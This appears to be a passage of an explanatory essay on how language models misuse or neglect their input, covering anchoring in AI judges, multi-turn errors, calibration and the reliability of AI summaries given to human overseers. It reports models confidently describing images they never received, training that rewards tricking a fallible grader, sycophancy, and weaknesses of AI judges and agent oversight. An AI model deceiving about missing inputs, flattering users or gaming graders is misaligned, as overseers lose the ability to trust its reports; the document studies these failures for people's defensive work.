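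These experiments show that an early cue can change a model's answer, but they don't test whether the model neglects later evidence, because the prompts contain none. The number in the prompts is also irrelevant, unlike the ferry headline, so a model that shifts its answer towards that number is using information it should ignore.

### Earlier verdicts

Developers often have one model grade another's work, and the grader's context may contain the grade from a previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether the old grade affects the new one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. Some prompts presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Including repeats,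 the study attempted 192,000 evaluations.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell detectably in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The two increases in pass rate were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

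It's less clear that the previous score acted as an anchor. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. Every previous score was a fail, so the model may have responded only to the fact that another judge had rejected the text. For one summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, as anchoring would predict. The experiment included no high previous scores, so it can't show whether those would raise a grade.

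A second test is closer to the ferry article because the earlier verdict was a specific wrong answer. GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, and people had already labelled each message correctly. Of 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it saw only the message and 25 when it also saw the classifier's label. On another 219 messages, adding a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 saw the whole message each time, so an early verdict can block a correction even when the model has all the evidence. But the prompt presented the label as a real earlier judgement, and giving such a judgement some weight isn't unreasonable.

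Telling the model to disregard the old verdict helped on the messages, where the wrong labels no longer lowered average accuracy, but not on the summary. There, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, and an instruction to analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement tasks that includes anchoring. That average also covers other biases, such as the sunk-cost effect, so anchoring itself may not have worsened. Removing the old verdict from the context is safer when the grader doesn't need it.

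### Weaker anchoring and repeated estimates

Some newer models barely respond to irrelevant numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two studies that found weaker anchoring in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It also cites a third study that found stronger GPT models remained susceptible even with step-by-step prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also lowered its grades in the experiment with AI judges.

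Jhang's own experiment used factual questions with anchors set at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index is:

ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For a true value of 300, the anchors are 200 and 450. A model that answers 240 after the low anchor and 360 after the high one has an index of ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.25), or 0.5.

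GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had low indices, but a model that can already answer a question correctly is unlikely to change its answer. In a preliminary screening, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the model's formal anchoring tests. A low index on familiar facts doesn't show that a model would resist a misleading headline about something new.

Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one had opposite effects in two models. It lowered the index from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B, which ran without reasoning, but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages rather than formal tests.

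In a related and firmer result, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further from 100% and Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer. Asking for more estimates can therefore make a model rely less on a plainly stated fact, perhaps because it prompts a range of values when only one is correct.

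### Answering before the user has finished

In conversation, a model's own early guess can become a misleading cue. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions across several messages. One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages explain that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers after the first or second message has to guess the missing details.

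Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instructions one piece at a time. Splitting the instructions removed little information, since models given all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95% of their original performance. Receiving the pieces one at a time also made results vary far more between runs. A model's good and bad runs on the same instructions differed by about 50 points on average.

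Models scored lower when they answered early. On coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and answering early may not be the cause, because models may answer early on particular kinds of problem. In a more informative test with two models, the researchers repeated all the user's information, either once in a final message or in every message.

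| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when its latest message repeated all the information from the earlier conversation than when it received the same pieces without that conversation. Its own earlier answers are the most likely cause. When the models eventually wrote correct programs, these were on average 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions, which suggests that parts of the earlier attempts remained in them.

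The models also used the input unevenly in these conversations. In one task, the user supplied new documents in each message and asked for an updated summary. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message, but only 8% were to documents from the second and another 8% to documents from the third. This pattern resembles the U-shaped curve for long contexts more than it resembles headline reading.

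Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what users mean, not to a lack of ability, and report that a method for correcting the misunderstanding substantially reduces the loss. Their point is fair, since the models in the original test weren't told that more information was coming. But the two explanations are compatible, because a misunderstanding could lead a model to answer too soon, and that answer could then distort later ones. The original test used models from 2025 or earlier, so its figures may not reflect the size of the problem in current models.

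### Familiar questions with changed details

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The solution takes seven crossings. If the farmer has only a goat, and the boat has room for both, one crossing is enough. A model that still answers seven has matched the opening to the familiar puzzle and given the stock answer, even though the prompt states the details that change it.

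This error comes from prior knowledge that a familiar phrase brings up, though it looks like headline reading. One way to check is to keep the logic and change the wording, such as by having a technician take a crate up in a lift. If the model then answers correctly, it can solve the problem, and the familiar wording misled it.

SimpleBench, which has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, includes trick questions of roughly this sort. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's makers have struck out a claim on its web page that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. The best models are therefore about as good as people on the test as a whole. The test also covers space, time and social situations, so the overall score doesn't measure how often a model gives a stock answer.

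*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four, each made up of a question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries.

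The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if a model answered every variant correctly on every try, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't apply it consistently.

Random errors alone would lower the figure, so it doesn't show that the variants trigger stock answers. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time if its errors were random. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. In current models, then, failures on easy questions come more often from misreading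 an image than from recognising a familiar sentence and ignoring the rest.

### Files and images that never arrived

A model may also answer when it has only the question. If someone tries to attach the ferry article and the upload fails, the model can still write a plausible summary from the request "Summarize the attached article about Ruth Pell staying on at Norwick Ferries."

OpenAI tested whether models would answer questions about missing images by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies 87% of responses by o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the nonexistent images on 86.7% of questions in the same test. When web-browsing tools were broken, the deception rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for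 GPT-5.

Training can encourage this behaviour. OpenAI explains that a model may learn to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader because doing so successfully earns a high reward. For GPT-5, the company created tasks with missing content or broken tools and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

The missing-image test closely resembles that training, which may make the improvement look broader than it is. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a wider set of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases and o3 recognised 44%.

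### Separating the causes

A change to the prompt can help separate the causes of these errors.

| What goes wrong | Main cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| An early answer survives new details | Partial use of the input | Start a new conversation with all the details |
| A changed puzzle gets the usual answer | Prior knowledge | Keep the logic and change the wording |
| The model repeats a user's guess or an old label | Deference | Remove the guess or label |
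| The model describes a missing file | No input beyond the request | Ask for an exact quotation from the file |

A wrong reading can have more than one cause. When a user asks "Pell still runs it, right?", the model's tendency to defer to the user adds to the influence of the headline and its training. In the search experiments, users' wrong guesses misled the agent partly because it deferred to the user and partly because the guesses changed which pages it found. Removing one influence at a time shows which ones the error depends on.

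Training also affects how much a model defers to users. On OpenAI's measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052, where lower is better. The measure doesn't test whether a model corrects a false claim about a document, so it gives only a rough idea of how GPT-5 would handle the question about Pell.

### Tone, stated probability and calibration

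"Pell runs the company" has a more confident tone than "Pell appears to run the company", but a model can write the firmer sentence even when the alternative was almost as likely. A stated probability is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right over many answers, so that about 80% of the answers it calls 80% likely are correct.

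The probability a model assigns to its next token is a separate measure of confidence, and it can be high for conflicting judgments of the same text. In the creative-writing example, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a score starting with 5 when the prompt included no earlier verdict, and almost 100% to a score starting with 4 when it included one.

Declining to answer is often more useful than answering in softer wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time without web access. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right about as often (22%) but wrong only 26% of the time, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

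To measure calibration, researchers can sort answers into groups by stated probability and calculate:

calibration error = √(Σ share of answers in the group × (average stated probability − accuracy)²)

Suppose a model's confidence is 90% on half its answers, and 60% of those are right. On the other half, its confidence is 60% and 50% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is √(0.5 × 30² + 0.5 × 10²), or about 22 points.

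Models have done much worse than this on hard expert questions. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results that Scale AI published in May 2026 for the benchmark of that name. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 51 points. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer with 100% confidence would have an error of about 54 points. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44% correctly, but its calibration error was lower, at 38 points. Newer models have replaced both, and the benchmark tests expert knowledge rather than the use of a supplied document.

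To test for headline reading, researchers could ask a model how likely it is that Pell still runs the company, first with only the headline and then with the full article, and repeat this for many stories. A sharp fall in the stated probability when the article includes paragraph nine, but not when that paragraph is removed, would be better evidence than good calibration that the model had used the full text. If nine in ten such headlines are still accurate, a model that reads only headlines and always says "90%" is perfectly calibrated but misses every correction.

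## Summaries written for human overseers

An overseer, the person who checks or approves what an AI system reports or does, often has to rely on the system's summary alone. If the summary omits a decisive fact from late in the source, the overseer knows no more than someone who read only the headline, even though the overseer didn't choose to skip anything.

### A true summary and a wrong approval

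Suppose Norwick Ferries has a 20-page report on an engine-room fire, and a manager must decide whether the ship can carry passengers again on Monday. An AI system provides this summary:

> A leaking fuel line caused a small fire in the engine room on 6 May. The crew put it out within four minutes, with no injuries. The shipyard has replaced the fuel line and tested both engines. A surveyor found no damage to the hull.

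All of this is true. But according to page 14, the automatic extinguishing system failed to go off, the crew had to use hand-held extinguishers, and engineers still haven't found the fault. The manager doesn't know this and approves the sailing. The sentence about the crew makes the mistake more likely, because a fire that lasted only four minutes suggests that the ship's fire protection worked.

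A false statement would have been easier to catch. If the summary gave four minutes and the report gave forty, the manager could search the report for "minutes" and see the mismatch. But nothing in the summary leads to page 14, so to find the omission, the manager would have to check whether each important fact in the report is in the summary, which takes at least as long as reading the report.

A missing fact also isn't necessarily an error, since a summary of about 50 words has to leave out more than 99% of an 8,000-word report. The manager can recognize a wrong number without knowing much about ships, but needs to know what matters for fire safety to judge whether an omission is a mistake.

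Common quality measures can also hide the problem. Every statement in the summary is correct, so its accuracy is 100%. If the summary includes 11 of the report's 12 important facts, its coverage is 92%, which looks good even though the omitted fact was reason enough to stop the sailing.

### Counting omissions in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly face this problem with AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a consultation for the doctor to check and sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had three commercial scribes write notes on the same 142 consultations, some with actors as patients and some scripted. This produced 565 notes, because one scribe writes two per consultation.

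To count the errors, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 compare every note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven passes each checked for one known kind of error, and the twelfth checked for anything else. Together they flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, with a third to settle disagreements, and 618 survived. These came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Many were duplicates, and the researchers estimate there were about 265 distinct errors.

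Of the 618 findings, 143 (23.1%) were omissions. In one case, the patient answered a question about allergies, and the note recorded a prescription but not the patient's allergy status. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

The difference may come largely from how strictly the reviewers judged. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review of 1,295 possible errors with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Omissions were the least likely to survive the strict review, at 6.1%, compared with 24.6% of fabrications and 32.2% of wrong doses. Reviewers can excuse a missing fact more easily than a wrong dose, because they can often argue that the fact wasn't worth recording.

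The 23.1% is therefore probably too low. Two clinicians also judged as genuine all 13 possible errors of various kinds that the models had rated important but rejected. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw and may tend to accept what a checker flags. The results are also closer when counted by note rather than by error. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and the one earlier audit that counted this way found them in 18%.

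These results don't link omissions to when a fact came up in the consultation. One scribe repeatedly left out the doctor's working diagnosis, which usually comes late in a consultation, but Fox and colleagues attribute this to that product's note format. In one of these cases, the note left out a diagnosis of gastroenteritis but still included the advice that followed from it.

### Why AI judges miss what isn't there

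AI judges, the models that grade other models' work, can check notes before a doctor sees them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested whether these judges can detect omissions.

They couldn't use existing clinician-written notes as an answer key, because all 98 they checked had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected a note until it contained all of them, and then made a flawed copy. The flawed copy lacked one fact in 293 pairs of notes and had an added or altered fact in another 202. Of 126 attempts to delete a fact completely, 55 failed, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

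The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed copy a lower score than the correct note, plus half the share of ties. If a judge orders 20 of 100 pairs correctly, reverses 10 and ties on 70, its paired score is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Eight versions of a judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. The table shows four of them. "Accuracy" marks versions prompted to check only whether the transcript supported the note, and "completeness" marks versions also prompted to check whether anything important was missing.

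| What the judge checked, and how | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, missing | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged correct notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one yes-or-no answer | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, eight scores combined | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, one yes-or-no answer | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight scores combined | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

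The last two columns are closer to real use, where a judge has one note and no correct copy to compare it with. Asking about completeness made the yes-or-no judge flag far more notes, but many of the notes it flagged were correct. Judges built on a Gemini model had a similar gap in paired scores, although one of them was better at flagging single notes.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves the judge no text to point at. They cite *AbsenceBench*, which found that models detect insertions in a document much better than deletions, and that marking each gap with a placeholder removes much of the difference. The paper's explanation is that models can't easily attend to a gap, because it contains no tokens. This can't be the whole explanation here, because the missing fact is still in the transcript, where a judge could find it and then look for a match in the note. An open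 question such as "Is anything missing?" doesn't make the judge do this.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough. Physicians also know what these messages should contain, whereas a manager who has never read a fire report may not think to ask about the extinguishing system.

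### Checking one fact at a time

Two methods worked better. Both list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. The first is a pipeline in which one model lists the facts without seeing the note and another grades how serious it would be to omit each one. The judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second method does the listing and checking in a single prompt, which an automatic optimizer wrote, and gives the model room to reason.

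| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flagged notes with a critical omission | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flagged correct notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the user receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much when there is one note per consultation, but the doctor can't tell from its flag what to look for. Both methods did badly when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the pipeline flagged none.

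Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 150 of them contain an omission, roughly the proportion in the census. The pipeline would flag about 37 of those 150 notes and 23 of the 850 correct ones, so a flag is worth acting on. The single prompt would flag about 55 notes with omissions and 53 correct ones. The pipeline would miss about 113 omissions in the 940 notes it didn't flag. An unflagged note would still have a 12% chance of containing an omission, compared with 15% before the check, so the absence of a flag is little reassurance.

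The single prompt gave full marks to more than 90% of the correct notes in the test, but to only 56% of real scribe notes in which the census had found no error. A clinic would therefore have to choose a new cut-off score using its own notes.

Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.570 for omissions. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and asking for a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Giving the ordinary judge more room to reason raised its omission score to 0.670, but its score for added and altered facts also rose, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

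How the verdicts are combined into a decision also matters. Correct notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. A coverage cut-off that flagged 2.1% of correct notes caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms. The ferry report's missing fact would also barely change an average.

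The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because it resembles the method the researchers used to build the test. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler fact-by-fact method with its own prompts had a similar paired score. In ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which judgment came from which sided with the pipeline every time. However, the physician is one of the study's authors, and there were only ten cases.

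### When a summary changes what a witness remembers

Someone who saw an event can compare a summary with their own memory of it, but the summary may change that memory. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) measured how often AI summaries of a video contain errors, then tested how a misleading summary affects people who have watched the video.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The animation had two versions that differed mainly in the road sign, and each model summarized each version five times. The models were instructed to write neutral, factual accounts of at least 300 words. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

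Lack of space can't explain this, because 300 words is ample for 25 seconds of video. The models may not have recognized the collision. One model wrote that the pedestrian stayed out of the road, which suggests that it misinterpreted the images rather than chose the wrong facts to include. We can therefore learn little from the result about which parts of a written report a model would leave out. Two similar clips, two models and one prompt are also too few to estimate a general error rate for video summaries.

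In the second part, people watched one version of the video and read a summary 24 to 48 hours later. They then took a recognition test that included a question about whether the sign was a stop sign or a yield sign. Of the 328 people in the analysis, those who had read an accurate summary answered correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%. They still remembered other details well, and 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

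The researchers had edited the misleading summaries to describe the wrong sign, so the experiment tested a false detail, not an omission. A summary that leaves out the collision gives the reader no competing version, so its effect could be weaker or different. Someone who had watched the video would also probably notice that the collision was missing, whereas the ferry manager never saw the fire.

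Telling readers that an AI wrote the summary didn't protect them from the false detail. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the detail had the same effect whether they believed a machine or a person had written the text, and regardless of how much they trusted AI.

A study of written police reports suggests the same. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. According to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in such a report can distort people's memory and perception of an incident. Having people actively review the report was one of two safeguards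 that gave partial protection.

Readers may also not notice how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they relied more on the reviews, but the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they said it was. The researchers conclude that making people more sceptical may not help, since the participants were already sceptical. Together with the result on labels, this suggests that a warning such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" is a weak safeguard.

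### People checking an agent's work

An agent that carries out a task produces a record of its steps for the user to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent's screen shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

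In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. Together they got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium's annual pass. One participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

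Most of the wrong recipe lists came from something very close to headline reading. The heading of the appetizer section was visible, but the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes below it. An entirely accurate summary of the agent's steps can still leave the user unaware of a section the agent never read.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, links from the answer to its sources, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found the most errors with the list, fewer with the source links, and the fewest with the flowchart. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it shows a sensible plan without showing whether each step worked.

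The researchers then used these findings to build a new interface, which they tested in the third study. The results below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples.

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the person missed an error | 0.85 |

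With the new interface, people found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. These results are still concerning because a developer who measured only speed and confidence would consider the interface a success, even though an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that the check worked.

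### Summaries passed between AI systems

The first reader of an AI system's summary is often another AI system. An agent on a long task may run out of room in its context and write a handoff summary for the agent that takes over. A lead agent may divide a task among sub-agents and receive only their reports. Either way, the model reading the summary can't use a fact it omits unless the model goes back to the source.

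Losses compound over several handoffs. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the fact about the extinguishing system, the chance that it survives three summaries in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The real figure could be higher if the agents all treat the fact as important, or lower if each summary is shorter than the last.

A handoff summary can also turn a passing remark into a rule. If the manager writes "Don't contact the shipyard tonight, they're closed", the summary might read "Do not contact the shipyard". The next agent doesn't have the original message, so it may follow this rule for the rest of the task and never ask the shipyard whether anyone has repaired the extinguishing system. The manager could catch this if the handoff quoted the message behind each rule, because a rule with no quotation would stand out.

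A sub-agent may report "no safety issues found in pages 11 to 20" because it read those pages and found nothing, or because the file failed to load. Models have confidently described images they never received, so the second is a real possibility. A lead agent that trusts the report without checking is in the same position as the participant who believed the record of the shopping cart. It may even do worse than with no report, since AI judges that see an earlier verdict can stick with it when the full text contradicts it. The sub-agent should therefore state which pages it received and quote something from each, and the lead agent should open a few of those pages itself.

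### Practical checks

Source links let the manager quickly check every statement in the summary and catch false claims, provided that someone follows them. A missing fact has no link, but the manager can still look for gaps in where the links lead. If they all point to pages 1 to 9, either the second half of the report contains nothing important or the summary has neglected it. Even a link to page 14 doesn't guarantee that the summary includes the important facts on that page, because the link might be there for something else on the page.

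Coverage by section addresses omissions more directly. The manager asks for one line on each page or section, even those with nothing that affects the decision. If the line for page 14 reads "nothing that affects the decision", the omission becomes a false statement that the manager can check. The method can still fail if the line mentions the crew's hand-held extinguishers but not the system that failed.

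In a better version, before reading the summary, the manager writes down the questions the decision depends on, such as "Did every safety system work?" and "What faults remain?", then asks for an answer and a quotation for each. This resembles the fact-by-fact checks on clinical notes and the list of requirements that helped people find errors in an agent's work. Writing the questions first also keeps the summary from influencing them. One missing or unsupported answer should be enough to hold up the approval. Because this check depends on the manager knowing what to ask, a separate model that hasn't seen the summary could list further facts from the report.

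Another option is to put pages 11 to 20 before pages 1 to 10 and request a second summary in a new conversation. This helps only if position affects what a summary leaves out, and none of the studies of clinical notes, memory or agent oversight tested that. Product reviews provide some evidence. ScienceBlog's *chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that about 10% of AI summaries favoured the opening of a review and dropped later material. One review began by praising a tablet and ended with the buyer returning the tablet. The 10% figure fits the modest lead bias in other summaries, but it doesn't show how often a model misses a decisive fact in a 20-page report.

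Suppose the fact on page 14 has a 30% chance of appearing in a summary of the original report and a 60% chance if it is moved nearer the start. The chance that at least one of the two summaries includes it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. Two summaries of the report in its original order would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, so much of the benefit comes from asking twice. Reordering adds nothing if position makes no difference. Agreement between the summaries doesn't prove that nothing is missing, because models tend to select the same facts. Moving whole sections is safer than shuffling paragraphs, which could confuse the order of events.

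Direct sampling means reading parts of the source without relying on the summary. For a single report, random sampling is a weak check. If the manager reads three of the 20 pages, the chance of reading page 14 is 15%, and reading ten pages raises it to 50%. The manager will do better by choosing pages that have no source links, or sections on failures and unfinished work.

Random sampling is more useful for judging a system that writes many summaries. If 15% of its summaries lack a critical fact, a reviewer who compares 20 of them with their full sources has a 96% chance of finding at least one such omission, assuming the reviewer recognizes it. Finding no omissions does not rule them out. If 5% of summaries lack a critical fact, a reviewer who checks 60 will still find no omissions about 5% of the time. An organization that relies on the system therefore needs to keep sampling, especially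 after the model or the kind of document changes.

The manager should read the report before making a decision as serious as Monday's sailing. Its 8,000 words take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.
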